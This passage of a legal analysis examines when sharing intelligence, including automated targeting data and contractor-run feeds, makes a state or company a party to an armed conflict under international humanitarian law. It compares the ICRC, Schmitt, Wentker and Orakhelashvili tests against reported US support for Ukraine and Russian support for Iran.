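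Wentker accepts that automation may also leave a state with less understanding of its partner's decisions, and even of its own. He suggests that the law may have to give more weight to the decision to deploy the system, but admits that it is reasonable to question how much such a general decision can establish. For example, a minister who approves a data link has not thereby approved any particular strike that later relies on it.

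A supplier's ignorance of individual strikes matters less under the ICRC's test than it may under Wentker's. Since 2024 the ICRC has asked whether operations objectively support a party, and its conditions do not require the supplier to know about each strike. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre, however, give weight to what the supplier knew or could have known. If the system records which of its proposals the recipient accepted, a supplier with access to those records would struggle to claim ignorance.

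Faster processing brings more intelligence within Ferraro's phrase. An analyst might take days to turn aerial photographs into a map, by which time the fighters have moved. Software that updates the same map every few minutes can keep it current enough to strike from. A partnership that began with sharing general information could therefore meet the test after a technical upgrade, without either government deciding to change the relationship.

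Wentker argues that a direct exchange of data between two countries' systems is still coordination and should count as much as a meeting between officers. That must be right under the ICRC's test as well, since linking two targeting systems is a fairly literal way of pooling military resources. But an enemy that could once observe liaison officers and joint headquarters is unlikely to observe a data connection.

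### Companies that supply the intelligence

A private company may collect the satellite images, write the targeting software or run the whole intelligence feed. The ICRC lists only states, international organisations and organised armed groups as possible supporters in its 2024 conditions. Greipl and colleagues argue that a company cannot be a party to an international armed conflict, and that to be a party to a non-international one it must meet the same criteria as any armed group.

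Few technology companies are likely to meet the ICRC's criteria for a non-state party to a conflict, which include having organised armed forces that can sustain military operations. A large software firm does have a headquarters, a chain of authority and disciplinary rules, and on those indicators it is better organised than many rebel movements.

Greipl and colleagues consider that an organised hacker group could become a party under the support-based approach through its cyber operations alone. Applying this reasoning to a company that runs a live targeting cell would strain the analogy, because the hackers' operations themselves disrupt the enemy, whereas the company provides information for someone else to act on. A firm that sells satellite images or software licences is even less like an armed group.

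#### The state behind the company

Who the company is working for will usually matter more. IHL has no rules of its own for attributing conduct, and the ICRC relies on general international law when it identifies the parties behind a multinational force. If the same method applies here, a state cannot avoid party status by outsourcing. If the foreign state in the example instructs a contractor to send live coordinates to the government, the feed is the state's own support.

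State responsibility is harder to establish when the relationship is looser. Greipl and colleagues describe the long-standing dispute over how much control makes a state responsible for a private group. For organised armed groups, the ICRC considers overall control sufficient, while the International Court of Justice requires effective control over the particular act. A software company will rarely be an organised armed group, so the relevant test may be effective control or proof of specific instructions.

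Now suppose the company sells its feed directly to the government fighting the rebels, and its home state only grants an export licence. The home state has not supplied the intelligence, and the licence alone should not make it a party to the conflict. It still has a duty to take feasible measures to prevent civilians under its authority, including the company's staff, from violating IHL.

#### Staff and servers

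The company's employees are civilians unless they belong to a party's armed forces, and in case of doubt the enemy must presume that they are not taking a direct part in hostilities. An employee who sends exact coordinates for a strike in progress may well be taking a direct part. Greipl and colleagues compare people who develop and sell cyber tools with workers in a munitions factory, who are not taking a direct part. By the same reasoning, an engineer who trains a targeting model keeps her civilian protection but may lose it if she operates the model during an attack.

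Employees who share warnings of cyber threats might be participating directly in hostilities if they do so to defend a military target, but not if they do so to defend a civilian object. Staff who protect a power company's network may not know whether the intruder is a criminal or an army.

The people who contribute to an AI system may far outnumber the staff of the company that runs it. *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical country under attack whose citizens report enemy movements to an AI platform that supports military decisions. One sighting among thousands is unlikely to be the main basis for a strike, so most of those citizens should remain protected from attack. The danger is that soldiers who see someone holding up a phone will assume that person is helping to target them.

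Outsourcing intelligence work to contractors changes the individual's legal position more than the state's. Once the foreign state is a party to the conflict, a soldier who sends coordinates for it is a lawful target even when off duty, but a civilian contractor who does the same work is not a lawful target when off duty.

A different rule applies to the company's servers, which become lawful targets if their use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying them would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Greipl and colleagues point out that the second condition may be hard to meet because networks can immediately reroute traffic. They recommend that companies separate military customers from civilian ones where feasible, so that an attack on the servers behind a targeting feed does not also cut off a hospital. If the servers or staff are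 in a country that is not a party to the conflict, an attacker must also comply with the UN Charter's limits on force, even if they have lost protection under IHL.

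## Whether the test applies to wars between states

The best-known disputes over shared intelligence concern Ukraine and Iran. Both are wars between states, but the ICRC wrote its test for non-international armed conflicts. Ferraro left wars between states out of his second article because he thought it was clear which rules apply to them. A foreign power that intervenes in a civil war may have to follow the law of international armed conflict, the less extensive law of non-international armed conflict, or both at once with different opponents. If it joins a war between states, the law of international armed conflict governs its relations with every state on the other side.

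This is correct, but it only establishes which rules bind a supporter that has already joined the conflict. For example, a third state might tell one side where an enemy warship is. Lawyers can agree that the law of international armed conflict is the only body of IHL that could apply between the third state and the ship's owner, and still disagree about whether it does.

The ICRC's 2024 opinion paper leaves open whether the support-based approach applies to wars between states. It explains the approach in its chapter on non-international conflicts. The chapter on wars between states covers consent, proxies and multinational forces, but has no separate heading for outside support. The paper says that giving or selling arms does not start an international conflict, but it lists hampering another state's military operations among hostile acts. Giving another state a warship's coordinates could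 fit either description, because it resembles supplying arms but may hamper the enemy navy's operations within the hour.

### Arguments for and against extending it

Droege and Tuck, the two ICRC lawyers, suggested in 2017 that similar reasoning could apply to support for a party to an international conflict. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of military law at West Point, took up the suggestion in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022). He attributes it to the ICRC, although Droege and Tuck were not writing on its behalf. He argues that a supporter's status depends on whether it takes part in the collective conduct of hostilities, and he finds it difficult to see why the same act should make a state a party to a war against rebels but not to a war against another state.

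A gap like the one Ferraro saw also exists in wars between states. These wars have no intensity threshold, but one still begins only when a state resorts to armed force. Wentker and colleagues give the example of targeting intelligence for an air strike, which is part of the hostilities during a war but would not necessarily start one. If lawyers assess each pair of states separately, a state could supply the coordinates for every strike and never become a party. Wentker and colleagues find it strange to require a state joining a war to do something that would be enough to start a new one.

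Some practice supports them. In 2003 the United States regarded Kuwait and Qatar as its co-belligerents against Iraq because they had let American forces operate from their territory, although neither had used force itself. *At war?* (Wentker, 2023) reports that Kuwait disputed the facts but not the legal consequences.

Opponents of extending the test to wars between states can also point to the lack of an intensity threshold in such wars. A supporting state that opens fire even once is normally a party already, so the gap the ICRC wanted to close is narrower between states. The extension would therefore matter only for states that help without firing, and it could make them parties very quickly. Wentker thinks a state becomes a party to an international conflict with its first qualifying contribution, and treats repetition only as useful evidence. On that view, supplying one set of coordinates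 could make every soldier in the supplying state's army a lawful target under IHL.

That result does not follow from the low threshold for starting a war. Wentker and colleagues themselves distinguish the conditions for a conflict to exist from the conditions for joining one. A lawyer could therefore accept that one shot starts an international conflict and still hold that a state that only sends information must send more than one message to join it.

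Joining an international conflict also has wider legal consequences for a state than joining a non-international one. IHL then generally applies throughout the state's territory, while this is unsettled for non-international conflicts. The state's status may also affect how other treaties apply. The Montreux Convention, for example, sets different rules for warships in the Turkish straits depending on whether Turkey is a belligerent.

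The largest worry is escalation, especially between nuclear powers. *Joining in Wars* (Wentker, Lieber Institute, 2024) states that Ukraine's supporters have consistently tied their political red lines to the legal threshold for becoming a party to the conflict. An easily met test might then discourage governments from helping a victim of aggression, or give the aggressor an excuse to widen the war. Party status does not authorise an attack under the UN Charter, but a hostile government may act as if it did. *The United States and Allies Provide Military and Intelligence Support to Ukraine* (Eichensehr, 2022) quotes an anonymous American official who warned that American legal definitions of entering the war were "not Mr. Putin's definitions".

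This is a reason to set the threshold with care, not to do without a test. Wentker reports that a government lawyer who commented on his 2024 book in EJIL: Talk!'s *Party Status to Armed Conflict* thought clear criteria could reduce misunderstandings between enemies. The more basic difficulty is that states have not agreed on any criteria. Schmitt accepts that his approach remains a proposal until states adopt it, and the ICRC's test has an uncertain legal basis even in the conflicts for which the ICRC wrote it.

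### How the rival tests treat intelligence

In a standard handbook published in 2008, Sir Christopher Greenwood wrote that support is generally an act of war if it is closely related in space and time to measures that harm the adversary, but he excluded intelligence, money and political backing. Schmitt agrees that this close relationship is required but disagrees with excluding intelligence. Schmitt seems right, since a message giving a ship's position can come minutes before the missile that sinks it.

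Schmitt considers four factors: whether the supplier intends to contribute to specific operations, how far its help benefits them, how integral the help is, and how soon the recipient uses it. In practice he separates intelligence largely by the level of warfare it serves. Information about Russia's overall intentions is strategic and does not count, nor does a broad picture of the campaign, such as the main axes of attack, the order of battle or troop morale. Tactical intelligence counts if it pinpoints a target for a particular attack or lets Ukrainian forces quickly avoid a particular strike.

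The outcome can depend on intent alone. If the United States gave Ukraine a ship's position without meaning to help it attack the ship or escape a specific attack, Schmitt would not treat the United States as a party to the conflict, even if Ukraine then sank the ship. The ICRC's more objective test would be more likely to make the United States a party. Schmitt's test is also easier to evade, because a government can say that it was only giving its partner a general picture of the sea.

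Wentker requires knowledge of the facts instead of an intention to help. Under his 2023 test, a state becomes a party by knowingly making an operational contribution that is directly connected to harm to the adversary. It must also coordinate with its partner closely enough to take part in decisions about the operations. Locating and verifying a target meets the first requirement because both are steps in the targeting process. The coordination requirement is stricter than the ICRC's condition, which a state can meet through pooling or coordination without a say in decisions.

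A year later, Wentker and colleagues required only "some degree of cooperation or coordination", and thought that sharing intelligence on a specific target involves a significant amount of it. They exclude routine sharing under a standing agreement and material that only helps assess the enemy's capabilities. They treat real-time delivery as useful evidence, but as neither necessary nor sufficient. Their test could therefore cover sharing a target's location that the recipient uses weeks later, which Ferraro's phrase about immediate use would probably exclude.

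Warnings are hard to classify under a test based on harm. If a warning lets Ukraine move a radar before a missile lands, Russia wastes the missile but may suffer no other damage. Schmitt would count the warning if it was meant to help Ukraine escape that strike. Wentker and colleagues count intelligence that enables a partner to disrupt a specific targeting operation, but moving the radar does not obviously disrupt one. The ICRC's wording, which refers to a direct impact on the enemy's ability to carry out operations, fits the case better.

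In an April 2025 comment on Wentker's book on the blog EJIL: Talk!, Marko Milanovic identified a weakness in this kind of reasoning. By Wentker's summary, deciding how close a state's conduct must be to military harm is a normative judgement, and the law does not fully spell out the basis for it. Wentker largely concedes this. He had hoped that general theories of causation would help him draw the line, but they were little use. The ICRC's requirement of a "direct" contribution has the same problem. Milanovic also thought the link between governments' red lines and party status was tenuous, because a sensible policy need not match the legal threshold.

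Alexander Orakhelashvili, a professor at Birmingham, would abandon the "co-party" reasoning altogether. He argues in *Legal arguments and political cost* that a state joins an international armed conflict only if it uses force itself and its forces enter an actual military confrontation. He treats anything less as aid or assistance, which may make the state responsible for its partner's violations, or even for aggression, but does not make it a party. He therefore thinks that lending territory for the invasion of Iraq could have made a state a co-aggressor without making it a party to the war. For him, the decisive question is whose combat activity it is, and it remains the recipient's if the recipient decides for itself how to use the information it is given.

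Orakhelashvili also complains that phrases such as "some degree" and "sufficient link" provide no standard for judging the facts. This criticism is fair, and his own rule is much clearer. But his rule would let a state plan each of its partner's air raids without becoming a party to the conflict, as long as somebody else flew the aircraft. He also doubts that a resort to force is enough to create an international conflict without a sustained confrontation. This view conflicts with the Tadić definition, which the ICRC regards as customary law.

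The table applies the tests to four kinds of intelligence. The ICRC has not applied its test to wars between states, so the answers in its column are inferences, as are several of the less certain answers in the other columns.

| Intelligence supplied | ICRC's test, if extended | Schmitt | Wentker and colleagues | Orakhelashvili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assessment of the enemy's plans | No | No | No | No |
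| Exact position of a target, struck within minutes | Yes, but the amount needed is unsettled | Yes, if the supplier means to help the attack | Yes, if the supplier knows how the recipient uses it | No |
| Exact position of a target, struck weeks later | Doubtful | Less likely | Possible | No |
| Warning that lets the recipient escape a particular strike | Probably | Yes, if the supplier means it to | Probably | No |

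### American intelligence for Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within two weeks, the White House had reportedly changed its guidance to remove obstacles to sharing intelligence, after concern in Congress that Ukraine was not receiving real-time targeting data. By mid-April, according to Eichensehr, the United States was reportedly supplying targeting data for offensives to recapture territory in Donbas and Crimea. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress on 3 May that the United States had "opened the pipes".

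Schmitt collected press reports that link this intelligence to particular attacks. The United States supplied the locations of Russia's mobile headquarters, and Ukrainian forces combined them with their own intercepts to direct artillery strikes that killed Russian officers. When Ukraine asked about a ship in the Black Sea, the Americans identified it as the cruiser *Moskva* and confirmed its position. Ukraine then sank it. Officials said Washington had not known an attack was coming.

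The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, denied that the United States gave Ukraine the locations of senior commanders or took part in its targeting decisions. He said Ukraine combined the information with its own and made its own decisions. Western governments maintained that they would not take steps that made them parties to the war. Russian officials replied that Washington was "essentially coordinating and developing military operations" and so participating directly. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, accused NATO of fighting Russia through a proxy.

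Wentker thinks the American denial may imply that more specific help would have brought the United States closer to party status. That is possible, but a government might deny such help to avoid provoking Russia. Washington's earlier legal statements are better evidence. It had said in connection with Iraq that a state was not its co-belligerent if its contribution had "no direct nexus with belligerent or hostile activities", and it later referred to "direct operational support". Supplying the position of a headquarters that artillery is about to shell would seem to meet either standard.

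If the reports about the headquarters are accurate, the United States probably met the substance of the ICRC's test. Mobile headquarters move often, so Ukraine had to use the information quickly, and the United States shared it repeatedly. The original conditions leave some doubt about whether a state that helps from outside Ukraine "intervenes" there. Schmitt tentatively concludes that the states providing such intelligence had arguably become parties to the conflict. Wentker finds "a good case" for the same conclusion, but Wentker's 2023 coordination requirement would be hard to satisfy if Kirby was right that the United States had no part in targeting decisions. Under Orakhelashvili's rule, the United States was not a party because Ukrainians fired the weapons.

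The *Moskva* is a harder case. On the officials' account, Schmitt would not count the reply about the ship, because Washington did not intend to help with the attack. Wentker's knowledge requirement would lead to the same result, although an official who confirms a Russian cruiser's position for a country at war with Russia has good reason to expect an attack. Under the ICRC's test, Washington's ignorance would not matter, and the reply would probably count as another contribution to the hostilities if Ukraine acted on it at once.

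None of this makes the sharing unlawful. Schmitt believes that supplying intelligence for another state's attacks is usually a use of force, but that collective self-defence justifies it in Ukraine's case. Orakhelashvili warns that a government invoking collective self-defence would be admitting involvement in hostilities, and that Ukraine would first have to ask for such help openly. Because no American or NATO troops were fighting on the ground, Schmitt considered the question of party status mainly political in practice.

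### Russian intelligence for Iran

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. On 6 March, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Russia is providing Iran intelligence to target U.S. forces, officials say* (2026) cited three officials who said Russia had passed Iran the locations of American warships and aircraft. Two days later, Kim and Madhani (2026) of the Associated Press reported, citing two officials, that Russia had supplied information that "could help" Iran strike such targets. The difference in wording matters legally because information may be useful for an attack without being part of one.

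The Middle East Institute's *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that Russia had been helping Iran. According to the paper, this help included satellite imagery for targeting American forces. The paper also cites Ukrainian disclosures that Russian satellites had photographed the British-American base on Diego Garcia and the Incirlik air base in Turkey.

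Russia's reported statements do not set out a legal position on whether it is a party to the war. The Kremlin denied offering to limit its help for Iran if Washington cut off similar help for Ukraine, according to the Middle East Forum's *Are China and Russia Already Involved in the Iran War?*. That denial leaves open whether Russia was sharing targets. Russia Matters reports that in April 2025 a deputy foreign minister told the Russian parliament that the country's new partnership treaty with Iran was not a mutual defence pact. Russia therefore had no duty to fight for Iran, but a state can become a party through its conduct without any such duty. On the American side, Caine confirmed that Russia had helped Iran, but that does not amount to calling Russia a party.

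Legal analysis of Russia's position also seems scarce. Soliday (2026), in *The Russia-Iran Partnership*, for instance, is concerned with why Moscow helps Iran.

The type of information reported is close to the clearest case under the ICRC's test, because the position of a moving warship is soon out of date and Iran would have had to use it quickly. But unlike the reports about American intelligence and the *Moskva*, the public reports do not tie a particular Russian message to a particular Iranian strike. Russia probably met the substance of the test if Iran used the information to carry out strikes and Russia kept sending it, but probably not if Iran used it only to follow the general movements of the American fleet.

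Taking a satellite picture of a base is not support unless Russia passes the picture on to Iran. Iran hardly needed Russia's help to locate Diego Garcia, but a picture showing where bombers were parked that morning would be targeting intelligence.

Schmitt's intent requirement looks easier to satisfy here than in the *Moskva* case, since there are few innocent reasons to send a country at war the current positions of its enemy's ships. Wentker's original test is harder to meet, because passing on locations does not show that Russia had any part in Iran's decisions. Repeated sharing of specific targets would probably count as enough coordination under the looser version he and his colleagues published in 2024. For Orakhelashvili, Russia remains outside the war unless its own forces join the fighting.

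The Middle East Institute also reports that Russia delivered drone components and promised Iran hundreds of portable air-defence systems and thousands of missiles. These weapons could harm American forces more than a list of ship positions could, yet under all the tests, ordinary arms supplies are not enough to make a state a party to the conflict.

IHL applies equally to both sides, so anyone who considers Russia a party because it sent Iran the positions of American ships has to conclude the same about the United States if it gave Ukraine comparable information on comparable terms. On the public evidence, the case that the United States was a party in 2022 is better documented than the case that Russia was one in 2026. The UN Charter may still treat the two states differently. Ukraine was defending itself against an unlawful invasion, so Russia had no right to attack the states that lawfully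 helped Ukraine. Whether the United States could lawfully have used force against Russia in 2026 would depend on whether Russia's help amounted to an armed attack, and on whether Iran was acting in lawful self-defence.
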